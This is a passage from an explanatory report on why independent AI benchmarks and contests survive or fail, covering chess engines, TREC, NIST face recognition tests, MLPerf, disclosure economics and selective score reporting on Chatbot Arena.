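AlphaZero's lead was about half as large in the second match, and the difference is too big to be chance. There were also more draws, as Romstad had predicted for normal conditions. The two papers describe slightly different training arrangements for AlphaZero, so the match conditions may not explain the whole change. Still, the critics seem to have been right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, although AlphaZero was probably the stronger program anyway.

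The main opponent was still the 2016 version of Stockfish, but DeepMind's AlphaZero also won matches against a version from January 2018 and against one with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with the white pieces.

All of these scores were still self-reported. DeepMind published 210 of the games with its announcement of AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), so grandmasters could study how the program played. It did not publish the program, so they couldn't test it against opponents of their choice.

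### Leela Chess Zero tests the method

Romstad had suggested in 2017 that volunteers might reproduce AlphaZero's approach by pooling their computers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that grew out of a Go program by Pascutto, did that. It managed only four draws in seven games at the 2018 world championship events, but then rose from one of TCEC's lower divisions to the final, where it lost to Stockfish 50.5 to 49.5. It beat Stockfish the next season, in May 2019, with 14 wins, seven losses and 79 draws, and won again in 2020.

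These matches were a fairer test than DeepMind's because the organisers had no program competing. The organisers still had to decide how much hardware to give each side. Leela needs graphics processors and Stockfish uses ordinary ones, so there is no neutral way to equate their hardware, and a slightly different choice could easily have reversed a one-point result. But Leela's results over several seasons make it hard to doubt that a program trained by playing itself could compete with the best conventional one.

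Leela's results confirm DeepMind's claim about the method, but they don't establish how strong AlphaZero was. Leela had its own networks and several later improvements, and it faced newer versions of Stockfish, so its results can't be used to calculate a rating for AlphaZero, which never played in public.

The method also spread independently of the world championship. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that runs well on ordinary processors, and Stockfish has won every main TCEC season since mid-2020. By the 2022 world championship, all the top programs used neural networks. The Baron, the only entrant that didn't, lost every game in the main event.

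### When anyone can run the systems

Stockfish's team stayed away from the world championship for years, but the engine's strength was still well known because anyone could run it. Nobody could independently measure AlphaZero, which DeepMind neither released nor entered in public tournaments. This suggests that a field can lose little when a contest ends if anyone can run the systems it compared, because a new organiser can then test them without their makers' cooperation.

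Access to the leading programs isn't always enough to replace a contest. After the ImageNet contest ended, researchers could download many of the leading image-recognition models, but they kept testing them on the same photographs. Chess is unusual because two programs produce a new test every time they play, and the rules determine the winner without paid judges or a hidden answer key. Someone still has to choose openings and provide computers, but that costs much less than collecting and labelling 100,000 pictures.

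Models available only through a company's service partly meet the condition. Outsiders can give them new questions and score the answers without the company entering a competition, as WMT's organisers did with Gemini and as several groups now do regularly through paid access. But the company can change or withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the test, whereas anyone can still download the 2016 version of Stockfish. The company also decides how much computing power goes into each answer, and it receives the test questions, so they are no longer fully secret after the first use. Outsiders cannot test its unreleased models, just as they could not test AlphaZero in 2017.

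## Which independent tests survived, and what kept them going?

Three independent tests have lasted. NIST runs one for text search and another for face recognition, and an industry consortium runs MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware. Comparing only fields that lost their main contests, such as speech recognition, image recognition and chess, would make independent testing look more fragile than it is.

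### How TREC decides which documents are relevant

Around 1990, Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager behind the early speech tests, asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to help build a large document collection for a DARPA programme. Harman persuaded DARPA to share the collection and proposed a workshop where researchers could compare their search methods (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*). The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took place in 1992 with about 750,000 documents, while the largest collection in common use until then had about 12,000.

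Entrants receive the documents and a set of questions, run their own systems, and return a list of documents for each question, with the most promising first. To score the lists, the organisers need to know which documents are relevant, but nobody could read 750,000 documents for every question.

TREC's solution is pooling. For each question, the organisers take the top documents, traditionally 100, from each entrant's list and remove the duplicates. Fifty lists would produce at most 5,000 documents, and usually far fewer, because the systems find many of the same ones. A human assessor reads everything in the pool, without knowing which system found it, and marks each document as relevant or not. TREC counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

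A common score is average precision. If *R* is the number of documents known to be relevant, and *P*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* results that are relevant, then

average precision = (1/*R*) × the sum of *P*(*k*) over every position *k* that holds a relevant document.

Researchers can use the assessors' judgements to score new systems years later, but a new system gets no credit for relevant documents that every original entrant missed. Suppose only two documents are relevant and a system ranks them first and fourth. Its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If the first-ranked document never entered the pool, TREC's records list only the fourth-ranked document as relevant, and the score falls to 1/4 = 0.25.

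Researchers test how much this matters by removing the relevant documents that only one group found, then scoring that group as if it had never entered. On TREC's early news collections, most scores barely changed. A larger collection from 2005 was less reliable. Its pools favoured documents that repeated the words of the question, and one unusual entry would have scored much lower if it had not contributed to the pools. Old TREC collections are therefore more reliable for comparing systems that resemble the original entrants than for testing a new kind of search. The answer key also gets worse for everyone else when a strong group doesn't enter TREC.

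Reusing a test makes it possible to compare results from different years, which NIST's telephone speech tests of 2000 and 2004 allowed only roughly. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis in which Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested successive versions of their search system on the 1992 collection and found that its results improved by 20 to 25% a year on average. Some of that gain could have come from familiarity with the old collection.

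### Search companies at TREC

Companies took part in TREC mainly through their research teams. NIST's *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* reports that IBM's contributors to a book about TREC wrote that taking part had helped improve the company's products. Microsoft researchers also entered, and from 2019 TREC used questions that people had typed into Bing, the company's search engine. But TREC never ranked the public versions of Google, Bing and Yahoo.

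Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search. He also told RTI International, which carried out the 2010 study, that TREC had influenced web search less since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. Several researchers who answered RTI's survey wanted TREC to bring in more companies and persuade them to share data.

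TREC forbids entrants to base advertising claims on its results, and NIST (2011) describes the research as "precompetitive". The ban makes a bad result less damaging to a company, but also gives its sales department little reason to want a good one. Outsiders could learn from TREC which search methods worked, but not which commercial search engine was best.

### What TREC returned per dollar

NIST commissioned RTI in 2008 to estimate what TREC had been worth. RTI asked researchers directly how much value they had received from TREC's resources, a method economists call contingent valuation. Of the 404 people who replied, 93 worked in the United States. RTI added up the benefits and costs from 1991 to 2009 and discounted them at 7% a year, so later dollars counted for less.

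| | Without extrapolation | Extrapolated to other US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted benefits | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Discounted costs | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar | $3.35 | $5.07 |

These estimates come from people who liked the programme, and all but one or two of the 93 had used TREC's test collections. Nobody had to pay the amount they named. RTI also compared TREC with a world in which no public agency supported it, so the ratio doesn't show whether a different programme would have done better. But even if the respondents had named three times the true value, the benefits would have covered the roughly $29 million in 2009 dollars that NIST and its partners spent over those 19 years, or about $1.5 million a year.

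RTI also calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009. This figure is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the respondents' guess that TREC caused 32% of the improvement in web search over that decade. Varian's comment in the same study suggests that this share is too high. The estimate of $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar doesn't include those hours.

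### Face recognition software that NIST runs itself

In NIST's face recognition tests, developers hand over their software and NIST runs it, which is the reverse of TREC's arrangement. In a one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In a one-to-many test, it searches a database for the person in a photograph.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) set out the rules for NIST's face recognition test in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A developer signs an agreement and sends a finished program that runs on NIST's Linux computers. NIST first runs the program on sample images to check that its output matches the output from the developer's machine, and then runs it on the hidden test. The program may not learn from the test images or contact a server. If NIST catches a program trying to do either,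 NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

Developers may submit once every four months, partly because NIST wants to limit how quickly they can tune their software to the test. That gives them about three scores a year, far fewer than the ImageNet server allowed.

The images include visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from child abuse cases, which NIST could not lawfully give to developers. Other agencies, including the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, assembled some of the collections, according to NIST's *Questions for Charles H. Romine* (2019). Three full-time employees ran the tests that year, and a fourth looked after the computers.

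Even a careful test can produce a misleading headline number. Romine, who directed NIST's information technology laboratory, told Congress that some algorithms were up to 99.7% accurate. When a congressman asked what that meant, NIST explained that the software had failed to identify 0.3% of the people it should have found. The number didn't measure how often the software picked out the wrong person, the error that could lead police to an innocent suspect.

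### Why sellers to governments enter

Companies enter NIST's tests because government buyers look at the results. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* quotes an executive at the Japanese company NEC's American subsidiary as saying, "Federal agencies don't make buying decisions without checking with NIST." The State Department chose the company IDEMIA to screen passport applications, citing its accuracy in NIST's tests relative to other suppliers from outside Russia and China. The chief executive of Ever AI, a smaller company, described "a pretty steady stream of customers" after its results came out.

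Russian and Chinese companies held the top six places in the one-to-one test at the time, so the US government wasn't choosing suppliers by rank alone. A good NIST result got a company considered, but politics and price could still decide the contract. IBM and Amazon sold face recognition to local police in the United States without having entered NIST's tests.

### Amazon's reasons and an outside audit

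In early 2019, Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, explained Amazon's absence from NIST's test in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition ran on many of Amazon's own computers and combined several models with other software. Wood wrote that nobody could download it for testing elsewhere, and that testing its parts separately would not reproduce what customers used. He offered to work with NIST on testing the online service. An earlier version of the post, quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, contrasted Rekognition with the "simple computer vision model" that NIST's test could handle.

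Amazon did face an obstacle, since NIST's rules excluded any program that had to contact a server. NIST also could hardly have sent Amazon its mugshots and abuse images without giving up the test's secrecy. But Microsoft, which also sold face recognition through the cloud, had prepared a version for NIST and come first in the one-to-many test. Amazon's explanation shows why entering would have taken work and why the result might have differed from what customers got, but not that Amazon was unable to enter.

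Wood was responding to an audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They didn't need Amazon to submit an entry, because they used its online service as any software developer would. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had earlier tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ told men from women in photographs of members of parliament. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated that test and added Amazon and Kairos, a small American company.

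| Errors in August 2018 | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% | 0% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% | 0% |

Amazon objected that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. That was fair, and the audit can't be used to estimate how often Rekognition would match the wrong person. But Amazon also sold the labelling feature, and its 31% error rate for one group was a serious fault.

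Wood also complained that the auditors had used a version that Amazon had since improved, and had not disclosed the confidence level they required. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups, but outsiders could not check that result. IBM's figures show that the confidence level can make a large difference. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, counting only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The auditors counted every answer and found 16.97%.

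The three companies in the original audit all released new versions within about seven months of learning the results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and those for lighter-skinned men hardly changed. The companies might have improved their products anyway, and there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to compare them with. But the group the audit had singled out saw the biggest gains, so the audit probably influenced what the companies worked on.

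### What happened after the audit

In December 2019 NIST published its own study of demographic differences, which did test face matching. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Most of the algorithms wrongly matched Black women 10 to 100 times as often as white men, according to Privacy SOS, a site of the ACLU of Massachusetts, which wanted to halt government use of the technology. The study answered Amazon's objection for the industry in general but not for Rekognition, because Amazon had again not submitted it and NIST stressed that accuracy depends on the particular algorithm, its use and the data.

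Amazon stayed out of a voluntary test, gave a reason, and publicly offered NIST another way to test the service. Privacy SOS called Amazon's absence a refusal and took it as evidence that the company put its reputation ahead of independent checks, which goes further than the facts support.

Amazon stopped selling face recognition to police in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon extended the planned one-year pause indefinitely in May 2021 without explanation. The missing NIST result had not stopped police sales in the two years before the pause. Critics had been able to cite the audit during that time, but IBM and Microsoft announced restrictions in the same month as Amazon, so the protests seem to have mattered more.

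### The face tests in 2026

NIST's tests continue under new names, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, but with interruptions. A lapse in government funding in the winter of 2018–19 helped delay the demographic study. In mid-2025, NIST put the tests on hold for a computer upgrade (Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*), and it suspended them that October when the US government shut down. During the shutdown it processed no submissions and answered no inquiries (Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*).

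NIST was publishing results again by January 2026. In the March update, two developers entered for the first time and half a dozen others returned with new software (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). By August the gaps between the leading one-to-many systems were narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). This is an early sign of saturation, although developers could still compete on harder images and larger databases. The one-to-one leaders changed again in September, but the differences between demographic groups persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

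*NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October NIST set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy for developers who want to enter the one-to-many test. NIST had already required "high accuracy" for entry (NIST, 2019). An entry threshold saves computing time, but it also keeps weak systems that a buyer might want to know about out of the published one-to-many results.

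NIST is now extending hidden testing to other kinds of AI. In July 2026 it opened a voluntary programme in which developers can compare their models on the same data, which NIST keeps out of model training (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AITE FAQ* lists the first three tasks, which concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so for now the programme measures a few specialised skills.

### MLPerf lets competitors check the results

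MLPerf measures how fast computers run known AI models, so it has no hidden answers. Researchers from companies and universities started it in 2018. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose members include the main chip makers, now runs it. The training test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. The inference tests measure how quickly a trained model produces answers while meeting a minimum accuracy and, in some tests, a maximum delay.

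MLPerf entrants run the tests on their own machines and submit the results with code and logs. Before publication, entrants in the same round can inspect one another's submissions and raise objections. If a review committee decides that an entry broke the rules, the entrant has to correct or withdraw it. Competitors are good reviewers because they know the tricks and have a reason to look for them. These checks are part of every round, so they don't depend on a rival choosing to publish a rebuttal, as IBM did in speech recognition. But peer review works less well against a practice that all the entrants use, since none of them gains by objecting.

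Most comparisons come from MLPerf's closed division, where everyone runs an equivalent model so that differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that drives it. An open division allows entrants to change the model. MLCommons also controls how companies use the MLPerf name in advertising. Companies must identify the test, its version and the particular entry, disclose relevant differences when they compare systems, and label any result that hasn't gone through the review as unverified.

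These rules do little to prevent selective reporting. A company can choose to enter only the tests on which its hardware does well, and can withdraw a disappointing result before publication. MLPerf publishes no overall score that would penalise a company for skipping tests. Nvidia has usually entered nearly every test, while many competitors have entered only a few. A buyer can trust that a published result followed the rules, but can't infer from it that the chip would do as well on the tests its maker skipped.

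### What the surviving tests have in common

| | TREC | NIST face tests | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds the organiser | US government | US government | Mostly companies in the industry |
| Who runs the system | Entrant | NIST | Entrant |
| What entrants gain | Data, judgements and publications | Evidence for government buyers | Reviewed results they can advertise |
| Cost of staying away | Low | High for federal sales, lower elsewhere | Depends on what buyers ask for |

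TREC and the face tests probably benefit from being part of a government laboratory's regular work, which can stop for a shutdown and then restart with the same staff. Neither a government organiser nor low cost can be the whole explanation. NIST also ran the speech and translation series that ended, and CASP was cheap too but nearly closed when its grant ran out. MLPerf avoids the risk of a government shutdown, but it depends on the companies it tests.

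All three also replace their tasks. TREC has added searches of video, legal documents and spam, NIST has added new kinds of photographs, and MLPerf swaps old models for newer ones. This makes results somewhat harder to compare between years, but it gives entrants a reason to return after they have mastered the old task.

TREC has lasted even though companies face little pressure to enter. A search company that stays out can still use the collections and read the papers, and its customers won't notice. Companies have more reason to enter the face tests, but only if their customers ask for the results. Amazon could sell to local police without a NIST score because the departments didn't insist on one.

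NIST also can't test as many systems as WMT's organisers can, because it needs a signed agreement and a copy of the software. But it can keep its images secret and knows exactly which program it tested. Raji and Buolamwini, who sent photographs to Amazon's servers, couldn't be sure of either.

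## Why do leading developers stay away, and what can be inferred from their absence?

Amazon explained why it had stayed out of NIST's face recognition tests, but most of the absent developers in these histories never gave a reason. They may have expected to do badly. Economists have studied when that inference is fair, mostly in markets where sellers can choose whether to publish an independent rating. Their work suggests that withholding a rating is usually a sign of poor quality, but a weaker sign than it seems, and that the best sellers sometimes withhold theirs too.

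### Stated and inferred reasons

A contest may end because its task is finished. The ICGA gave this reason for closing the chess championship. ImageNet's organisers never quite said the same, so the explanation that their contest had no room left for improvement is inferred from its final scores.

A competition may run out of money, as CASP nearly did when its NIH grant ended in 2025. This cause is the easiest to document because grants have end dates, but we can infer nothing from it about anyone's system.

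Some developers may stay away because the rules require something they can't or won't hand over. NIST needed a program it could run on its own computers, but Amazon said Rekognition couldn't be downloaded. Requiring entrants to describe their methods could also put companies off.

A leading developer may have more to lose than to gain by entering. DeepMind had won CASP twice by 2022, so a third win would have added little to its reputation, and a defeat would have made news. This explanation is only an inference from DeepMind's position. The company had also published AlphaFold 2's code, so its method was in the contest anyway.

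Leading developers may stay out of contests for fear of leaking secrets. None of the developers in these histories gave this reason, so the evidence is indirect. A company that guards its code as closely as DeepMind at first guarded AlphaFold 3's might well avoid a meeting where winners explain their methods. But DeepMind had entered CASP before with private software, so secrecy is at best a partial explanation.

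Finally, the organiser may refuse the entry. In 2015, ImageNet's organisers asked Baidu to stay away for 12 months because it had made more submissions than the rules allowed. The organisers published this reason, so outsiders don't need to guess why Baidu was absent.

A company's stated reason for not competing can be true but incomplete. If it expects to lose and there is also a technical obstacle, it will naturally mention the obstacle.

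| Series | Ending or absence | Reason | Basis | What outsiders used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST conversational speech tests | Ended in 2009 | Unknown | None | Old recordings, later a public leaderboard |
| ImageNet | Ended in 2017 | Little room to improve | Inferred | Public validation images |
| World Computer Chess Championship | Stockfish absent | Travel costs and rules on authorship | Inferred | Online tournaments and rating lists |
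| World Computer Chess Championship | Ended in 2024 | Goal reached | Stated | Online tournaments and rating lists |
| CASP | DeepMind absent in 2022 | Little to gain from a third win | Inferred | AlphaFold 2's published code |
| CASP | Grant ended in 2025 | Money | Documented | Emergency support and a donation kept it open |
| NIST face tests | Amazon absent | Test could not take an online service | Stated | An audit through the online service |
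| WMT | Google did not enter Gemini in 2025 | Unknown | None | Translations the organisers collected |

As in chess, outsiders managed best where they could get at the system itself, whatever the reason for the gap.

### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses an example to show that even a seller with no competitors should tell the whole truth. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it. He can keep quiet, but he can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. A seller with seven apples does better by promising "at least seven" than "at least six". So a buyer who hears "at least six" can conclude that there are exactly six, and one who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty.

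Milgrom (1981) reached the same result independently in *Good News and Bad News*. He considered a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume the missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to hide nothing.

The argument also applies to developers deciding whether to publish an independent score. Suppose five developers have systems of quality 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and each knows its own. Buyers value a system at its published score, or at the average quality of all the unpublished systems if it has none. If no one publishes, buyers value each system at 70, so the two best developers gain by publishing. Once they do, the average for the remaining three falls to 60, which gives the next developer a reason to publish, a process economists call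 unravelling.

| Still silent | Buyers' estimate | Who publishes if it is free | Who publishes if it costs 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 80 and 90 | 80 and 90, who keep 72 and 82 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 70 | 70, who keeps 62 |
| 50, 60 | 55 | 60 | Nobody, since 60 would keep only 52 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody | Not reached |

When publishing is free, only the worst developer has nothing to gain from it, and buyers correctly value its system at 50. If a developer loses the equivalent of 8 points by publishing, which could be a fee, engineers' time or the value of a method that rivals might copy, the developers with systems worth 50 and 60 both stay silent. At a loss of 11 points, the developer with a system worth 70 would stay silent too. So even in this simple model, an observer who assumed every silent developer was the worst in the field would often be wrong.

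Unravelling also depends on buyers knowing that the developer has a score to hide. Suppose each of the five levels has many developers, half of whom have never taken the test, and buyers can't tell which half. Publishing is free again, but developers with scores of 50 and 60 now do better by keeping quiet, because the silent group includes untested developers of every quality and averages about 66.

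This is a serious limitation for blind contests, where nobody has a score until after entering. A developer can get a fair idea of how it would do by trying old questions in private, but outsiders rarely know whether it has done so.

The audience also has to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information from another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, much as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. If buyers in the example still valued silent developers' systems at 70 after the best had left the silent group, developers with systems worth 50 or 60 would lose nothing by staying silent. A contest held every year or two gives its audience few chances to learn what an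 absence means.

### Why the best may stay silent too

In all these versions, the developers that have scores but stay silent are the weaker ones. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) explain how the best can also gain from silence when the audience has another source of information. They call this countersignalling.

Their example is a job interview. Low, medium and high types of applicant are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and low and high types are equally common. Medium and high types both had good school grades. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always recommends high types, never low types, and medium types half the time. Applicants must decide whether to mention their grades before they know what the boss will say.

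Suppose the employer believes that only medium types mention their grades, and so offers 700 to anyone who does. If a medium type keeps quiet, the employer will take her for a high type or a low type, depending on whether the boss recommends her, and she can expect (400 + 900)/2 = 650. So she mentions her grades. A high type knows that the boss will recommend her, so she keeps quiet and gets 900 instead of 700. Low types would have to lie about their grades to get 700, and they keep quiet as long as lying costs them at least 300. No type gains by behaving differently, so the best and worst applicants both stay silent.

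Silence can still be a high type's best choice if the boss makes some mistakes. If he gives a quarter of the low and high types the wrong recommendation, a high type who stays silent can still expect 712.5. If he gets 30% of them wrong, she can expect only 690 and should mention her grades. Countersignalling therefore requires fairly good independent evidence about the people who stay silent. Even with that evidence, it may not happen, because the general model also allows outcomes in which the best speak up.

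Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory with two games, only one of which included the extra information. At first, high-quality players behaved almost identically in both. With experience, many of them countersignalled in the game with the extra information, and almost none did in the other.

The model also implies a way to bring the strongest developers back. If the signal becomes too hard for medium types to send, they stop sending it, and high types can no longer stand out by withholding it. Feltovich and colleagues give the example of a harder assignment that prompts able students to start doing the work. A contest that most entrants find easy may put off the strongest developer for similar reasons, and harder tasks might persuade it to return.

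Among the contests, Stockfish is the closest example of countersignalling. Anyone could see its strength from online tournaments, so its absence from the world championship hardly hurt its reputation. But for countersignalling, staying away has to make people think better of the absentee than entering would. There is no sign that Stockfish's team intended this, and the trouble of entering is a simpler explanation. Countersignalling is a poor excuse for a company with an unreleased system, since the public has little other evidence about the system.

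### Restaurants that turned down an A

Researchers usually cannot check how good the absentees were, but they could for restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona. From October 2011, managers there had to decide before each routine hygiene inspection whether the county should post the resulting letter grade online, much as entrants in a blind contest commit before seeing their results. The county published the detailed violations either way, so Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, could work out the grades that managers had chosen not to post.

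Managers agreed to have the grade posted in 58% of inspections. The share was 66% when the result was an A, 49% when it was a B, and 30% when it was a C or D. Restaurants that opted out therefore had worse results on average, but 49% of them would still have had an A. These figures imply that about 60% of all inspections merited an A, so learning that a restaurant had opted out should have lowered a diner's estimate of the chance of an A only from about 60% to 49%.

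Among restaurants that merited an A, the cleanest were less likely to take part. Of those with no violations at their latest inspection, 60% had agreed to disclosure, compared with 67% of those with one to three minor violations. A-grade restaurants with better Yelp reviews were also less likely to agree, which fits countersignalling's requirement that customers have another source of information. Bederson and colleagues considered several other explanations, including uncertainty about the grade and inattentive customers, and concluded that countersignalling fitted best.

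That conclusion is plausible, but a gap of seven percentage points is small, and managers of popular restaurants may not have bothered to take part. Most of the cleanest restaurants took part. Voluntary disclosure still left many grades unposted, and *False Modesty* notes that such gaps in disclosure have led many communities to make it compulsory.

### Health plans that stopped publishing

American health plans in the 1990s are an example of sellers that could see their scores before deciding whether to make them public. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are insurers that generally cover care only from doctors they have contracts with, so patients have good reason to check an HMO's quality before joining. A non-profit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), collected standard measures of the plans' quality, such as rates of breast cancer screening and child immunisation.

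Of the 329 plans that published their scores in 1997, 161 (49%) withdrew the next year. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) withdrew in 1999. The odds of withdrawing in 1998 were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest third for quality as for plans in the highest third, after adjusting for the type of plan and how it collected its data. In 1999 they were 5.7 times as high. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 17.7, but in both years the lowest-quality plans were more likely to withdraw than the highest-quality ones.

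Odds ratios can make differences seem larger than the underlying probabilities do. If the middle third of plans withdrew at the average rate, the 1998 ratio would mean that roughly 65% of the worst third and 34% of the best third withdrew. A withdrawal would then have been about twice as likely to come from the worst third as from the best. In 1999 the corresponding figures would be about 37% and 9%, which makes a withdrawal that year considerably stronger evidence that a plan was among the worst.

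Leaving after a poor result is therefore a worse sign than never entering. DeepMind left CASP after winning, so its absence in 2022 doesn't fit this pattern.

Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives* examines whether competition makes health plans more willing to be rated. Jin followed 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998, looking mainly at whether they applied for NCQA accreditation. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation, and NCQA published its refusals as well as its approvals. By the end of 1998, only 36% of plans had sought accreditation, although they covered 69% of HMO patients.

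In the simplest version of unravelling, the number of competitors doesn't matter. Jin found that a plan was 10% less likely to make its first application for each additional competitor. Counties with more plans were more likely to have at least one applicant and got their first applicant sooner, but a smaller share of their plans applied.

Jin suggests that plans used the decision whether to be rated to set themselves apart. Patients responded to overall ratings but not to detailed measures, so a second accredited plan would have looked much like the first. A rival could do better by differing in some other way, perhaps on price. The study shows a correlation, and she acknowledges that plans willing to be rated may have preferred to move into areas with few competitors. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that competition alone will bring every developer into a common test.

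### Reading a single absence

A developer missing from a list of results may have tried and failed. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain in *Fear of Rejection?* that certifiers may hide unsuccessful applicants, partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection. MLPerf's entrants can withdraw a result before publication, so outsiders can't distinguish a disappointing score from a decision not to enter. Organisers could make absences much easier to interpret by publishing whom they invited, who declined and who withdrew.

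An observer can't tell from one absence how good a system is or where it would have ranked. In the job interview example, a silent applicant could be worth 400 or 900. An observer can reasonably think less of the system if entering took little money or effort, similar companies entered, and the developer probably knew roughly how the system would score. The absence should count for less if good evidence about the system exists elsewhere, because that evidence is a better guide to quality and also gives the developer less reason to enter.

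Amazon could have entered Rekognition in NIST's face recognition tests, though doing so would have been awkward. Given its absence, an observer could fairly say that nobody had independently established how well Rekognition matched faces. Claiming that Amazon was hiding a bad result would require more evidence, such as a leaked score or a withdrawal after a private trial.

A developer's choice of tests is more informative when it is repeated. If a chip maker enters the same few MLPerf tests every round while its rivals enter the others, cost is a less convincing excuse for skipping those, because the company already has the staff and procedures to take part. It may still have good reasons, such as a chip designed for one kind of work, but a buyer with a different kind of work should want to see the missing results.

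It is often better to test a system without its maker's participation. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, distinguish raters that need sellers to take part from raters that can use public information. The Leapfrog Group has to get its data from the hospitals it rates, whereas *U.S. News & World Report* can rank colleges without their participation. WMT's organisers and the auditors of Rekognition also tested systems without the makers taking part. To test an unreleased model, however, outsiders have to persuade the developer to give them access.

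## How far can scores move when developers choose what to report?

A developer that stays out of a shared test can still publish its own scores. It then chooses which model, test, settings and attempt to report, and any of these choices can raise the score without the developer reporting a false number. Luck alone may add two or three points, and changing the software around a model can add more than ten.

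### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a model can answer 80% of a certain kind of question, and it takes a test of 1,000 of them. Its score will depend partly on which questions it happens to get. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose the developer has 27 variants, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and publishes only the highest score. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The published score will therefore average 80 + 2.0 × 1.26 = 82.5%, although no variant is better than 80%.

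Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The best score from two variants is 0.7 points too high on average, the best from ten is 1.9 points too high, and the best from 200 is only 3.5 points too high.

The most important assumption is that the variants' scores are independent, which is usually false for variants of one model. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the expected gain from 27 variants halves to about 1.3 points. Shorter tests also allow larger gains. On GPQA Diamond, a popular set of only 198 difficult science questions, the best of 27 independent variants would score 5.7 points too high.

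Real variants also differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary about as much as scores vary by luck, the top score will average 3.6 points above the group's mean, and half of that lead will be real. Testing many variants is therefore a sensible way to choose a product. But it is a mistake to advertise the score used to make that choice, because luck inflates it. Testing the chosen variant on fresh questions would give an unbiased score.

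### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. On this website, later called LMArena and now Arena, users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *π* and assumes that

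probability that A beats B = *π*(A) / (*π*(A) + *π*(B)).

The published ratings work like Elo ratings in chess.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and withhold the results. Between January and March 2025, the team counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking and had complained to Arena that users seldom saw them.

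To measure the benefit, the team secretly submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which result to report benefits from that noise.

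The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

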